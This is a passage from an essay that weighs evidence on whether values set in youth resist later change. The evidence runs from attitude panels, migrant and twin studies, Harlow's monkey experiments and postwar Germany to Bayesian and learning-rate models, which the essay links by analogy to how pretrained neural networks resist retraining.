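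The impressionable-years hypothesis holds that people are most open to change in late adolescence and early adulthood, and that their openness then drops steeply and stays low. It goes back to the social psychologist Theodore Newcomb, who studied the women of Bennington College in Vermont in the 1930s. Most came from wealthy, conservative families and were taught by young supporters of Roosevelt's New Deal. Many became considerably more liberal by the time they left. Most were still liberal when Newcomb studied them again around 1960 and, with colleagues, in the 1980s. Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin (1989) then tested the hypothesis using national election surveys that had interviewed the same Americans several times. Attitudes were least stable among the youngest adults, became much more stable soon afterwards, and did not keep gaining stability with age. This was evidence against the rival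 increasing-persistence hypothesis, which holds that people gradually become less open to change throughout their lives.

The settled-dispositions account is less about when attitudes form than about how they change in adulthood. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) describe a person who begins adult life with a settled tendency to answer survey questions in a certain way. News, moods and arguments shift the person's answers temporarily, but they then return to the old baseline. Societies still change as younger people replace older ones.

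Byrnes and others who believe in lifelong openness expect new surroundings to have lasting effects at any age. In *Continuity and Change in Values in Midlife*, Stockard, Carpenter and Kahle (2014) call this the "situational influence" hypothesis and contrast it with "age stability".

Under all three accounts, people can give different answers in different years. The accounts differ on what happens after an answer changes, which researchers can observe with a panel, a survey that questions the same people at least three times.

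| Account | A changed answer from someone aged about 20 | A changed answer from someone aged about 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Impressionable years | Tends to last | Tends to revert |
| Settled by adulthood | Mostly reverts | Tends to revert |
| Lifelong openness | Tends to last | Tends to last |

Suppose that a woman rates her agreement with a statement about working mothers as 2 in the first round and 4 in the second. If she has updated her view, the best forecast for the third round is 4, and her first answer is out of date. If she has a settled disposition, both answers are equally good clues to it, and the best forecast is their average, 3. Kiley and Vaisey turned this into an equation:

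third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

The number φ is the weight given to the second answer compared with the first. It is .5 if people's views are settled and approaches 1 if changes in their views last. β reflects how consistently people answer, and α is a constant.

### What the panels found

Kiley and Vaisey applied the equation to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which interviewed American adults three times each over a four-year period between 2006 and 2014. For most questions, φ was between .5 and .6. About 40% of the questions showed no sign of lasting change. Their example is a question about legal abortion after rape, which had an unusually high φ of .62. Of 2,259 people, 257 switched sides between the first two rounds. If all of these switches had been passing moods or slips, about half of the switchers, or 129 people, should have given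 the new answer again in the third round. 147 did, so only about 18 people seem to have changed their minds for good.

Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, reanalysed the same questions separately in each of three panels, using a method that drew on all the answers rather than only the forecast of the last one. A model of settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of cases, a model of updating fitted better in 16%, and the rest were unclear. The updating model fitted better in every panel for only three questions, which concerned habits and possessions such as reading a newspaper, going to bars and having a gun at home.

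Kiley and Vaisey found some support for impressionable years, but it was patchy. Of the 108 questions with any sign of lasting change, only 22 showed a fairly consistent difference by age, and on most of these younger adults changed more. On political views and on whether most people can be trusted, they found no evidence of lasting change after the age of 30. Older people changed more on eight questions, including whether ageing parents should live with their children, which few people have to consider at 20. Because the survey excludes people under 18, it would miss a sensitive period that ended at 16.

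Two features of the method make people look more settled than they are. The constant α absorbs any change that everyone shares, so the four people who all moved up two points on tradition would count as unchanged. Four years is also a short time. If a different 1% of adults make a lasting change on some question every two years, about a fifth of adults will have changed after forty years.

Philipp Lersch used longer panels, some of which had followed people for decades, to argue that people remain open to change. In *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), he modeled each person with a starting point and a slope, which allowed for slow drift in one direction. This model described the answers better than fixed dispositions did for 297 of 428 measures. However, the drift was slow. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues estimated it at about .07 standard deviations in ten years in *Quantifying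 the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*.

Edelmann and colleagues think the two sides mostly agree on the facts but disagree about whether to ask if people change or how much they change. They took 609 questions from seven panels in five countries, set aside random variation, and divided the rest into differences between people that existed from the start and changes during the study. Change accounted for about 9% of this remaining variation for the typical question and never more than 26%. Its share was smallest for religious identification, gender roles and civil liberties, and largest for life satisfaction, personal finances and confidence in particular leaders or parties. When they compared longer and shorter records of the same question, change usually had a larger share in the longer one, as expected if people's answers keep drifting.

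For most adults, then, lasting change in attitudes is real but slow, though it is faster in early adulthood on at least some subjects. Some exceptions matter for values. American adults' views on gay rights shifted lastingly during the survey years, when many political leaders were changing sides, which supports Byrnes's use of gay marriage as an example. Opinion on legalising marijuana also moved a long way over the same period, but mainly because younger people replaced older ones. Adults also changed their views lastingly on whether children should obey or think for themselves, a question close to Schwartz's contrast between conformity and self-direction. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that becoming a parent may change people's minds on this question.

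### Moving to a new country

Surveys of people who stay in one culture can't show whether their values are stable because a sensitive period has ended or because they have encountered nothing new to learn. Migrants do encounter a new culture. If there is a sensitive period for learning a culture, people who move as children should adopt the new one more fully than people who move later, even after the same number of years there.

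Yasuko Minoura looked for such a period in *A Sensitive Period for the Incorporation of a Cultural Meaning System* (1992), a study of Japanese children growing up in the United States. According to Perez, she followed 75 students over ten years and placed the sensitive period between the ages of 9 and 15. She thought friends outside the family mattered more at that age than what younger children learned at home. A sensitive period this late would count against the version of premise 2 about infancy, because it begins long after a child's first bond.

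But her design could not show that age at arrival was responsible. The participants were all about high-school age when she interviewed them, so those who had arrived younger had also been there longer. Studies of children who all entered an institution at birth have the same problem.

In *Evidence for a Sensitive Period for Acculturation*, Cheung, Chudek and Heine (2011) questioned 232 people who had moved from Hong Kong to Vancouver at ages from 1 to 50 and had lived in Canada for between 2 and 39 years. Participants said how far they identified with mainstream North American culture, for instance whether they enjoyed its humour, and answered similar questions about Chinese culture. Among people who had come as children, those who had been in Canada longer identified more with North American culture. This was not true of people who had come as adults, and among the oldest arrivals, those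 who had been there longer identified with it slightly less. The researchers put the dividing line at an arrival age of about 14½.

That number makes the window seem sharper than the study could have shown. The statistical model assumed that the yearly gain shrinks by the same small amount with each additional year of age at arrival, so it could not detect a sudden drop. The age of 14½ is only where the gain stops being statistically distinguishable from zero, and it would probably have been later with more participants.

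The design also did not fully separate age from exposure. All the participants were adults, so anyone who had arrived at age five had been in Canada for at least thirteen years. The study therefore never observed child migrants in their first years there, the period when adult migrants did much of any adapting they did. Because a person's current age is their age at arrival plus the years since, Cheung and colleagues could not adjust for it separately. They also point out that children and adults spend their time in different settings in a new country. A seven-year-old spends all day in a Canadian classroom, while a forty-year-old may work and shop among other people from Hong Kong. If that explains the result, adults learned less of the culture because they had less contact with it, and their capacity to learn it may not have declined.

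The same team, Chudek, Cheung and Heine (2015), then looked for the window in a wider population by questioning 569 immigrants to the United States online. Again, people who had arrived younger had taken on more of the culture, as had people who had been there longer, but the team found no similar sensitive window. Age of arrival may still have a gradual influence, but the evidence for a window that closes in the teens comes from one modest study and was not replicated in the larger one.

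These results are limited evidence about values, because the questions covered things like enjoying Canadian jokes, and someone can feel thoroughly Canadian while keeping her parents' views on duty and family. In Vancouver, identification with Chinese culture did not depend on age at arrival or time in Canada, so people seem to have added a culture without giving one up. Vancouver's large Chinese community may have made that easier. A better test would be to give Schwartz's questionnaire to migrants of different ages soon after they arrive, and again every few years.

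### Genes, family and individual experience

People could also keep the same values for decades because of something they never learned. Researchers estimate the influence of genes by comparing identical twins, who share essentially all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of those that vary between people. Both kinds normally grow up together. Suppose that the differences between people on some value come from genes (a share h²), from surroundings that make children in a family alike (c²), and from everything else, including measurement error (e²). The correlations between twins should then be

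identical twins: h² + c²

fraternal twins: ½h² + c²

If identical twins correlate at .50 and fraternal twins at .30, doubling the difference gives a heritability (h²) of .40, so genes account for 40% of the variation. That leaves 10% for the shared family and 50% for individual experience and error. The calculation assumes that parents treat identical twins no more alike than fraternal twins, and that couples do not resemble each other genetically. The second assumption is doubtful for politics and religion, because people tend to marry others who agree with them. Fraternal twins born to such couples will share more of the relevant genes than the formula allows for, so the calculation will count some genetic influence as family influence.

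*Beyond Culture and the Family* (2020), a review by Louise Twito and Ariel Knafo-Noam, reports that twin studies mostly find that genes account for a moderate share of the differences in people's values, individual experience for much of the rest and the shared family for little. For political attitudes, the influences change with age. Peter Hatemi and colleagues (2009) found no clear genetic influence in twins aged 9 to 17, who were alike because of their shared surroundings. A substantial genetic influence appeared in the early twenties, among those who had left home. This pattern fits Byrnes's view of upbringing.

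Adoption studies can help separate the effects of parenting from those of genes, because adopted children share a home with their parents but not the parents' genes. Emily Willoughby and colleagues (2021) compared political attitudes in 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were over 30 on average. Both genes and upbringing still made a difference. Genes had their largest effects on religiousness and social liberalism, while parenting had its largest effects on political orientation and egalitarianism. So Byrnes's claim that the effects of parenting fade is too strong for some political values, at least to the age of 30. But the study can't isolate the effects of the first three years, because these parents had eighteen years or more to influence their children, and most presumably still talk to them.

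Wright and colleagues note that people have sometimes mistaken the heritability of personality for proof that it can't change. Heritability measures how much of the variation among people, in their existing surroundings, comes from genetic differences. It is a poor guide to what would happen in surroundings few of them have experienced, such as a Romanian institution in the 1980s, which was far outside the range of homes in any twin study.

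### Stability without early learning

The panels can't show whether the high stability of adult values comes from childhood, as defenders of premise 2 might argue. Edelmann and colleagues stress that the stable part of people's answers reflects everything that happened before the first interview. For a woman who joins a panel at 66, that includes her marriage, career and retirement as well as her infancy. Vaisey and Kiley add that it reflects each respondent's habitual way of misreading a question or shading the answer, which can look exactly like a settled conviction.

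Genes could also explain some of the influence that *Sixteen going on sixty six* still detected after fifty years. A person's genes are the same at 16 and at 66, so they could have this effect even if no early lesson survived. Constant innate drives could do the same.

Values can also stay the same because a person's surroundings do. When Newcomb followed up with the Bennington women, many had married liberal men and had liberal friends. College may have fixed their politics permanently, or it may have led them to choose husbands and friends who rewarded those politics for decades. Kiley and Vaisey found a similar pattern in their surveys, where changes in churchgoing and party membership were more likely to last than changes in private opinions. People who start going to church, for example, make friends there who expect them to keep attending.

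Newer data on college graduates raise the same difficulty. Edelmann and colleagues found that graduates' answers changed less than other Americans' on more than 80% of General Social Survey questions, and suggest that college may crystallise people's views. But graduates may have settled their views before they enrolled, or moved afterwards into jobs and neighbourhoods where nobody challenged those views.

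To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to study people whose surroundings changed sharply through no choice of their own, such as conscripts, children whose parents emigrate, and citizens of a state that tries to change their values. If values learned early resist change, these people should keep them even when everyone around them rewards different ones. Vaisey and Kiley do not determine whether this happens, and they warn that attitudes that look settled in their data could still change permanently if circumstances changed.

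## Whether later experience can change what was set early

Millions of Germans came under a new political order in 1945, and millions of East Germans did so again in 1990, while living in the same place. Surveys from later decades show whether the attitudes they had formed under the old order changed. Monkeys that spent their first months alone in a laboratory went through a harsher change and were observed more closely. These cases come closer than the panel surveys to testing premise 3, the claim that what early experience has shaped resists later reinforcement. Their implications depend on what "resists" means, because people call a trait "fixed" in at least four senses.

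### Four meanings of "fixed"

Suppose a woman learned as a child never to owe anyone money, and still avoids debt at fifty. Her rule is persistent if it has lasted while nothing tested it, perhaps because she has always earned enough. It is resistant if she keeps to it under pressure, for example by selling her car when her business fails instead of accepting a generous loan from her brother. It reverts if she abandons it under pressure and returns to it when the pressure ends. She might marry a man who buys everything on credit, do the same for ten years, and clear every debt soon after the divorce. The rule is irreversible if no known means can change it.

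Premise 3 requires resistance. Persistence is too weak to support it, as the example of the man in the like-minded village showed, and irreversibility is stronger than it requires. Resistance comes in degrees, so a report of it is of little use unless it describes the pressure to change. For example, the Romanian adoptees' overfriendliness was resistant to life in a good family, but professional help was associated with some improvement. Reversion is the easiest of the four to miss, because it looks like a lasting change while treatment continues.

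### Monkeys that grew up alone

In the 1960s, Harry Harlow's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin raised rhesus monkeys from birth in chambers where they could not see, hear or touch another monkey. After six months or more of total isolation, the monkeys huddled, rocked and clutched themselves, and hardly played with other monkeys or groomed them. As adults they mated badly or not at all, and most of the females that gave birth ignored or attacked their young. Three months of isolation caused only temporary problems. McKinney, Suomi and Harlow (1975), in *Experimental Psychopathology in Nonhuman Primates*, recall that researchers had considered the damage from longer isolation permanent because nothing they tried had reversed it.

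*Social Recovery by Isolation-Reared Monkeys* (Harlow and Suomi, 1971) describes several of those attempts and the first one that worked. The last row of the table comes from a 1975 experiment by Melinda Novak and Harlow. *Potential resilience treatments for orangutans (Pongo spp.)*, a review of ways to help rescued apes, summarises that experiment.

| Time in isolation | Treatment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
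| 6 months | Daily sessions with normal monkeys of the same age, for 8 months | The normal monkeys often attacked them; they eventually played a little, but only with each other |
| 12 months | Similar sessions | No recovery |
| 6 months | Two weeks with a heated cloth dummy, then life with another isolate | Less disturbed behaviour and some clumsy play, but no marked progress over 6 months |
| 6 months | Sessions with normal females three months younger, for about 6 months | Nearly normal behaviour at the age of one |
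| 12 months | Younger "therapist" monkeys again | Similar recovery |

Babies also changed some of the mothers that had grown up in isolation. The babies kept climbing back after each rejection, and from about the fourth month those that managed to cling received less punishment than the babies of normal mothers. Mothers that changed in this way treated their later babies adequately or well. Their sexual behaviour stayed abnormal, however, so they had recovered only the behaviour that their babies had prompted.

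In the treatment that succeeded, Harlow and Suomi paired four six-month-old male isolates with four three-month-old females, who were young enough to cling without attacking. Each male spent two hours a day, three days a week, with the female from the neighbouring cage, and later pairs of males met pairs of females in a playroom. At first the males huddled in a corner while the females clung to them. Within a week of the cage sessions, the males were clinging back. As the females grew, their play became more complicated, and they drew the males into it. At one year old, the males explored, moved about and played almost as much as the females. After six months of treatment, they rocked no more often than the females did.

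Among the earlier companions, normal monkeys of the same age gave the newcomers plenty of social contact but attacked them, and a cloth dummy was safe but offered only something to hold. The young females were gentle at first and became more demanding at about the pace the males could manage.

The males may also have lost less than their behaviour suggested. The females played chasing games with little contact, but by the end the males were mostly wrestling and mock biting, as males of their age normally do. They can't have learned that by copying the females. Some capacity for normal play had apparently survived isolation, and to use it the males needed companions that a frightened animal could play with.

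The recovery of four monkeys is enough to refute the claim that damage from isolation is irreversible, at least for animals treated immediately after six months of isolation. The earlier failures had shown only that those particular treatments didn't work. Adult mice likewise seemed to have outgrown social reward learning until researchers gave them a suitable drug. McKinney and colleagues accordingly reject a rigid critical-period account of isolation. But the older conclusion still circulates. The University of Oregon's *Harry F. Harlow, Monkey Love Experiments* describes the damage as reversible only if the deprivation lasted less than 90 days, and puts the human equivalent at six months.

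One of the failed treatments is especially relevant to premise 3 because it used reinforcement and little else. Experimenters gave isolates an electric shock when they failed to approach other monkeys, with limited success. The shock gave a frightened monkey a reason to move but didn't teach it what to do when it reached the other monkey, and a normal monkey of the same age might well attack it there. The result therefore doesn't show that early damage resists reward and punishment in particular. The young females, by contrast, started the contact themselves, so the isolates could find out that contact was pleasant before they had ever sought it.

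### Animals that did not recover

All the successes in the table came soon after isolation ended. *Development of Social Behavior in an Adult Total Isolate Rhesus Monkey* (Strongin, Gluck and Frank, 1977) reports a similar treatment of a female that had spent her first nine months in total isolation and the next ten years or so alone in a wire cage. The researchers housed her with a three-month-old infant for 20 weeks. Social behaviour rose from 0.7% of observed behaviour in the first four weeks to 16.6% in the last four. She slept with the infant, groomed it a little and sometimes let it suck. When the researchers swapped in an unfamiliar infant in the tenth week, she behaved much the same towards it.

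But she slapped and bit herself about as often as before. When the researchers moved her into a run with six other adults that had grown up in isolation, she stopped all social behaviour for the first two weeks, and she was still avoiding the others months later.

Her apparent reversion may have happened because she had learned only how to live with infants and then met adults, some of them aggressive. Giving her another infant would have tested this, because cuddling it at once would have shown that she had lost nothing. One animal also can't show what adults in general would do. Strongin and colleagues attribute her self-injury to the strength of habits built up over years. If they are right, the cause was a decade of practice rather than a window that closed in infancy.

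*Long-Term Evaluation of Abnormal Behavior in Adult Ex-laboratory Chimpanzees* (Kalcher-Sommersguter, Franz-Schaider and colleagues, 2013) reports on 18 adults that had each spent about 20 years in a single cage. Their overall amount of abnormal behaviour stayed the same over two years of living in groups. But the chimpanzees had suffered deprivation as adults as well as early in life, which leaves the same doubt about whether early deprivation alone explains the result.

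A recent experiment with mice avoids this problem because the isolation was short. In *Adolescent Social Isolation Induces Persistent Impairments in Emotional Discrimination and Helping Behavior*, Lee, Lu and Zuo (2026) kept mice alone for two weeks from weaning, at 21 days of age, and then housed them with at least two normal mice for two months. Most were sleeping beside their new companions within a day or two. After two months, however, they still did not distinguish a mouse that had just been through a stressful half-hour from one that had not, and they did not groom distressed mice as normal mice do. Mice isolated for two weeks as adults could still tell the difference, though they too groomed stressed mice less.

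Grooming a distressed companion is closer to concern for others than rocking or play is, so this is the best animal evidence that something resembling a value might resist later experience. Lee and colleagues write that renewed company "cannot" rescue the ability, but they tested only one treatment, ordinary companions, which had also failed with the monkeys. Zhang (2017), in *Consequences of early adverse rearing experience (EARE) on development*, a review of the primate research, concludes that at least partial recovery is possible but takes a combination of methods and considerable time.

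### Children schooled under Nazi rule

Between 1933 and 1945, German children learned to hate Jews in school and in the Hitler Youth, as well as from radio, print and film. In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, Voigtländer and Voth (2015) looked for traces of this half a century later in the German Social Survey, which asked a representative sample about Jews in 1996 and 2006. In *Taught to hate*, they give the example of a question on whether Jews try to exploit their status as victims for financial gain. Sokol (2015) reports in the *Jerusalem Post* that there were seven such questions, and that 21% of respondents wanted to deny Jews equal rights.

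Voigtländer and Voth found that committed antisemites, who gave extreme answers to many questions about Jews, were two to three times as common among people who had grown up under the Nazis as in the whole population. They also found that average opinions of Jews were much more negative among people born in the 1920s and 1930s. They think schooling was probably more effective than radio or cinema at instilling these views.

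These lessons came well after infancy. A child born in 1927 started school at about the time Hitler took power and turned 18 in 1945. If the teaching had a lasting effect on that child, it did so between the ages of six and 18. That is closer to the age at which surveys suggest values settle than to a window in the first years of life. Adults under the Nazis heard the same broadcasts and did not end up as hostile, which might suggest a sensitive period. But adults didn't sit in Nazi classrooms or join the Hitler Youth, so the effect of age is hard to separate from the effect of greater exposure here too.

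The study partly tests whether early beliefs resist later pressure to change. After the war, the state that had taught these beliefs was gone, and its successors condemned them. But nobody knows how much pressure any particular person faced to give them up. Someone who kept quiet at work could keep an old prejudice with little difficulty, and some people had neighbours who shared it. The increase was greatest among people from districts that had voted for antisemitic parties before 1914. Younger residents of the same areas were also more antisemitic, as History News Network reports. In an earlier working paper, *(Re-) Shaping Hatred*, Voigtländer and Voth (2012) also found evidence that parents pass these attitudes on to their children. In such places the belief may have persisted because family and neighbours continued to support it.

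The survey also can't show how much antisemitism had faded, because nobody had asked the same people in 1945. A difference between generations can last for decades even if most of the people who held a belief give it up. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of those who went through Nazi schools were committed antisemites at the end of the war, compared with 20% of everyone else, and that by 2000 the figures were 12% and 5%. The schooled generation would still be more than twice as likely as the rest to be committed antisemites, although four-fifths of its antisemites had given up the belief. Some of the difference in the survey might also exist because older Germans were more willing to tell an interviewer what they thought.

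Voigtländer and Voth emphasise that governments can change beliefs on a large scale. Many of the children who entered Nazi classrooms had spent their first years under the democratic Weimar Republic. But their earlier upbringing did make a difference. Voth told the *Jerusalem Post* that indoctrination "has to be compatible to something people already believe". This modestly supports premise 3, since the beliefs children bring from home may limit the effect of later teaching, even if they don't prevent it.

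### East and West Germans after reunification

For over forty years, East Germans lived under a communist state that ran most of the economy, while West Germans, with much the same history before 1945, lived under capitalism. In *Goodbye Lenin (or Not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) used this division as a natural experiment and found that, after reunification, East Germans favoured state intervention more than West Germans did. In the earlier working-paper version, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln report that the difference remained after they accounted for economic incentives, such as the greater benefit poorer people get from redistribution.

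The difference was greatest among older East Germans, who had lived under communism for longer. We would not expect this if childhood fixed political values. East Germans born in 1950 and in 1970 had all spent their whole childhood under communism, and those born in 1930 were already about 15 when the war ended. If the oldest people changed most, adults must have gone on learning from their surroundings. However, age brings other differences, such as pensions and the difficulty of finding a new job at 55.

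East Germans then moved towards the Western view. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that the gap would take one to two generations to close completely. They attributed about two-thirds of the convergence to people changing their minds, and the rest to younger people replacing older ones. On their figures, attitudes to the state were somewhat resistant to change, but they did change, even among people who had grown up entirely under communism.

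*Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (2023), an update, reports that 27 years after reunification, East Germans still favored redistribution more strongly than West Germans, and that the two groups were converging significantly more slowly than before. The gap could eventually close, or it could level off above zero. Signs of the Eastern preferences also appeared in people born after reunification, who presumably learned them at home. A gap between regions can therefore persist even if individuals' preferences can change.

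The change in people's circumstances was also incomplete. Reunification changed the laws and the currency at once, but it did not make the two halves of the country equally rich, and many East Germans kept the same neighbours and relatives. *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, a summary from the NBER, the American research institute that issued the working paper, mentions two possible sources of the original difference: schools had taught the virtues of communism, and people had got used to a large state. If habit was the main source, the slow change may reflect the time it takes to get used to something else rather than deep convictions.

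This history fits Byrnes's view of lifelong drift, but the drift was slow. Decades under a whole new economic system only partly changed people's opinions about the economy.

### A year with a mentor and six weeks of compassion training

The German surveys began after the attitudes had formed, and no researcher controlled what happened in between. Trials with children give better evidence of cause, though over shorter periods. Fabian Kosse and colleagues (2020), in *The Formation of Prosociality*, randomly gave some German primary school children a mentor for a year. Afterwards, the mentored children behaved more prosocially, helping, trusting and sharing with other people more than the children without mentors did. The difference remained at a follow-up two years later.

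This is the most direct evidence against strong resistance to change, because it concerns helpfulness itself and some of the measures were choices with real consequences. Before the programme, children from poorer families were less prosocial on average than children from richer ones, and the mentoring had the potential to close that gap. So a fairly mild intervention, a year of mentoring by a friendly adult, reduced a difference already present in the early school years, and the change had not reverted two years after the programme ended. But the children came from ordinary homes and their dispositions were only a few years old, so the trial can't show whether an adult's would change as easily.

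Compassion training for adolescents in foster care had no such success. Pasalich and colleagues' review describes a six-week programme, tested by Reddy and colleagues, that combined mindfulness with exercises from cognitive behaviour therapy to try to increase empathy and acceptance of others. The participants met in groups and were 14.7 years old on average. Afterwards, they did not differ significantly from a waiting-list group in their own ratings of their callous-unemotional traits, or on any other psychological or social measure. The researchers had also wanted caregivers' ratings, but lost them through a data collection error.

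The two trials differed in almost everything besides age, so they can't show that caring about others is open to change at eight and fixed by fifteen. The mentoring trial gave each child a year with a single adult, while the compassion trial gave teenagers six weeks in a group. The teenagers had lost their homes, and many had probably suffered abuse or neglect. The mentoring trial looked partly at how children behaved, but the compassion trial had only what teenagers wrote about themselves. The compassion trial does test resistance to change, but its treatment was so weak that it was likely to fail at any age. Its result, like that of the cloth dummies, shows that one treatment didn't work and leaves open whether another might.

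### Why these cases are weak evidence about reward

Premise 3 is about reinforcement, and almost none of these studies isolates reinforcement from other influences. A new government brings different laws, teachers, newspapers and information, as well as different rewards. A mentor pays attention to a child, sets an example and takes the child to new places. Kosse and colleagues' analysis suggests that role models and intense social contact explain the effect, and neither is a reward for behaving well. Even the young monkeys did several things at once, making contact feel safe, providing something to imitate and presumably offering companionship.

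Results like these could overstate or understate what reward can do by itself. They could overstate it because new surroundings also show people ways of living they would not otherwise have tried. A child who has never seen anyone share generously may not start doing so for a prize, but may copy a mentor who does. The results could understate it because rewards in ordinary life are irregular and often don't depend on the value in question. Postwar German society could punish antisemitic remarks but not unspoken antisemitic beliefs. A man could therefore learn to stop making such remarks and still hold the same belief at seventy as at seventeen.

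People also choose surroundings that suit the values they already hold, as the Bennington women may have done. A German who disliked Jews in 1950 could pick friends and a newspaper that did not challenge him, so his prejudice could seem resistant to change when it had merely not been tested. Choice can also make surroundings seem more influential than they are. A conservative who moves to a liberal city may have started changing her mind before she went, and the change may be wrongly attributed to the city. Caged monkeys can't choose their company, which is a large part of why the monkey experiments are easier to interpret, but they provide evidence about play and fear of contact and very little about values.

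The evidence so far counts against the strongest form of premise 3. Social behaviour that researchers had thought beyond recovery did recover under the right treatment, and attitudes formed under one political regime changed under another. The evidence is compatible with a weaker form of the premise, in which early learning slows later change. We do not yet know whether steady, well-aimed reward would meet the same resistance as a change of government.

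### What a clean test would need

A clean test would measure a value from choices in several settings before anyone tries to change it. The value should be one on which decent people differ, so that changing it does no harm. For example, some ten-year-olds think everyone who helped with a task should get an equal share of the prize, while others think those who did more should get more.

Researchers could then take the children who favour equal shares and randomly assign them to two groups at the same school, with the same teachers and lessons. Random assignment would prevent children from choosing a group where their old view was welcome. Children in one group would earn a token for each choice that favours effort over equality, while those in the other would receive just as many tokens whatever they chose. If only the first group's choices changed, rewarding those choices would be the cause.

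The follow-up would have to distinguish between different meanings of "fixed". If the first group hardly changed while tokens were available, the value was resistant to that amount of reward. If the children changed but went back to equal shares once the tokens stopped, the value reverted. The researchers would also have to observe the children's choices in private, with strangers and in situations where nobody had ever offered tokens, because a child who divides prizes by effort only when there is something to gain has learned a way to get tokens and kept the old standard. They would need to try larger rewards, longer periods and different methods before calling a value irreversible.

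Even this would test only whether values resist reward. To find out whether early values resist it more, researchers would have to compare people who acquired the same value at different ages. By adulthood, someone who learned a rule at five has usually followed it for longer than someone who learned it at 15, so the rule may be harder to change because it is older and more practised. Testing both people ten years after they learned the rule would give them equal practice, but one would then be 15 and the other 25. Researchers would therefore also need to reward each of them for adopting a completely new preference. If the 25-year-old learned the new preference just as fast, a general loss of the ability to learn could not explain any extra difficulty that person had in changing the old rule.

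## Why learners become harder to change

Premise 4 is that a pretrained network resists change for the same reason people do. It matters for this premise whether people become slower learners with age or only find particular old rules hard to give up, because a network could have one problem without the other.

### A timetable or the effects of learning

Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, describe two kinds of explanation for why adults find a new language harder than children do. Innate accounts attribute the difference to a timetable built into human development. In late childhood and adolescence, for example, the brain removes many connections it doesn't use. The molecular brakes in the visual cortex could be part of such a timetable.

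Experiential accounts hold that learning itself makes learners harder to change. One such account is based on small artificial networks, in which each unit produces an output between two extremes. Before training, most outputs lie near the middle of the range, where an error causes large changes in the network's weights. Learning pushes the outputs towards the extremes, where the same error changes the weights much less. The network can then get stuck while it is still making mistakes.

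Developers commonly make a neural network harder to change as training goes on by lowering its learning rate, which determines how far each error moves the network's weights. The rate starts high and falls on a fixed schedule. Developers can raise it again whenever they like, so a sensitive period that depends on the schedule is much easier to reopen than one that depends on proteins around nerve cells.

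### A child who counts kind acts

Even a learner with no timetable becomes harder to change as it gathers evidence. Suppose a girl is trying to work out how often people are kind. Before she has met anybody, she considers every frequency from never to always equally likely. Statisticians write this flat starting point as Beta(1,1), and it has the same effect as having already seen one kind act and one unkind one. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then gives

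estimate = (kind acts + 1) ÷ (encounters + 2)

Only one of her first ten encounters is kind, so her estimate is 2/12, or 0.17. She then moves to a better home, where 81 of her next 90 encounters are kind, and her estimate rises to 83/102, or 0.81. If the 90 encounters had come first, her estimate would have reached 0.89 and then fallen to the same 0.81 after the ten harsher ones.

She becomes much harder to change along the way. Her very first encounter moves the estimate by 0.17, from 0.50 to either 0.67 or 0.33. After a hundred encounters, one more kind act raises it by only 0.002, and one more unkind act lowers it by 0.008. Yet her early experience counts for no more than her later experience. To see why, we can write the same calculation as a series of corrections:

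new estimate = old estimate + rate × (what happened − old estimate)

Here "what happened" is 1 for a kind act and 0 for an unkind one. The rate on her nth encounter is 1/(n + 2), so the first encounter starts with a weight of one third. Each later encounter reduces the weight of all the earlier ones, which offsets the higher rate at the start, so after the hundredth encounter they all have the same weight, 1/102.

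A study may therefore find that children change more than adults after the same event, as adolescent mice did, without showing that the effect on children lasts longer.

A learner with a constant learning rate has the opposite bias. If the girl always corrects her estimate by 5% of the error, then her hundredth encounter has a weight of 5% and her first only about 0.03%. She stays as easy to change as ever, and her childhood has almost no influence on what she believes.

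Early experience gains extra weight when the rate falls faster than Bayes' rule requires. The last row of the table shows a rate that starts at one third, as hers did, but falls by a tenth with every encounter. The figures are averages over the possible orders of encounters within the harsh ten and within the kind ninety.

| Learning rate | Final estimate if the harsh ten come first | Final estimate if the kind ninety come first |
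|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Constant 5% | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| Starts at one third, falls by a tenth each time | 0.67 | 0.89 |

More exactly, an encounter gets more weight than the next one if 1 divided by the rate increases by more than 1 between them. Under Bayes' rule, this number increases by exactly 1 each time, from 3 to 4 to 5 and so on. A learner's rate would have to fall from 5% to below about 4.8% at the next encounter for the earlier one to get more weight. Whether early experience counts for more therefore depends on how fast the rate falls.

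### How an early belief can protect itself

An early belief can also last because it distorts later evidence. Suppose the girl follows Bayes' rule but mistakes every second kind act for an unkind one whenever her estimate is below one half. If the harsh ten encounters come first, she counts only about 40 of the next 81 kind acts as kind and ends with an estimate of about 0.42. If the kind ninety come first, her estimate will normally stay above one half, so she misreads nothing and ends at 0.81. The same hundred encounters now lead to different beliefs depending on their order, although her learning rate gives no extra weight to childhood.

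Astral Codex Ten's *More Thoughts On Critical Windows* calls a belief of this kind a "trapped prior". Its example is a relative who bit into a cherry tomato when he was very young, had it burst in his mouth, and still hates tomatoes in his thirties. The blog post suggests that children are more likely to form trapped priors because they make larger updates than adults, and that adults can no longer make an update large enough to escape them. This explanation combines distorted evidence with a falling learning rate. But the tomato story is an anecdote, and the post acknowledges as a difficulty that its author got over a childhood fear of drowning at a beach.

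A belief can also determine what evidence a person meets. If the girl avoids people after the ten harsh acts, her estimate will stay at 0.17 for as long as she keeps away. The estimate would still be easy to change, because a single kind act would raise it to 0.23. But she needs an encounter she wouldn't have chosen, like those Harlow's isolates had when young monkeys clung to them. Hubinger describes the same problem in reinforcement learning when he discusses behaviours that a model never tries.

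Entrenchment is a different mechanism, in which something learned becomes hard to change because so much else depends on it. A touch typist could memorise a new keyboard layout in an afternoon, but her years of practice at typing whole words depend on the old one. She can learn as well as ever, and her knowledge of where the letters are is no more deeply stored than anyone else's. Similarly, if the girl has chosen her friends, her job and her way of reading faces on the assumption that people are unkind, adopting a better estimate of how kind they are would require her to change those too.

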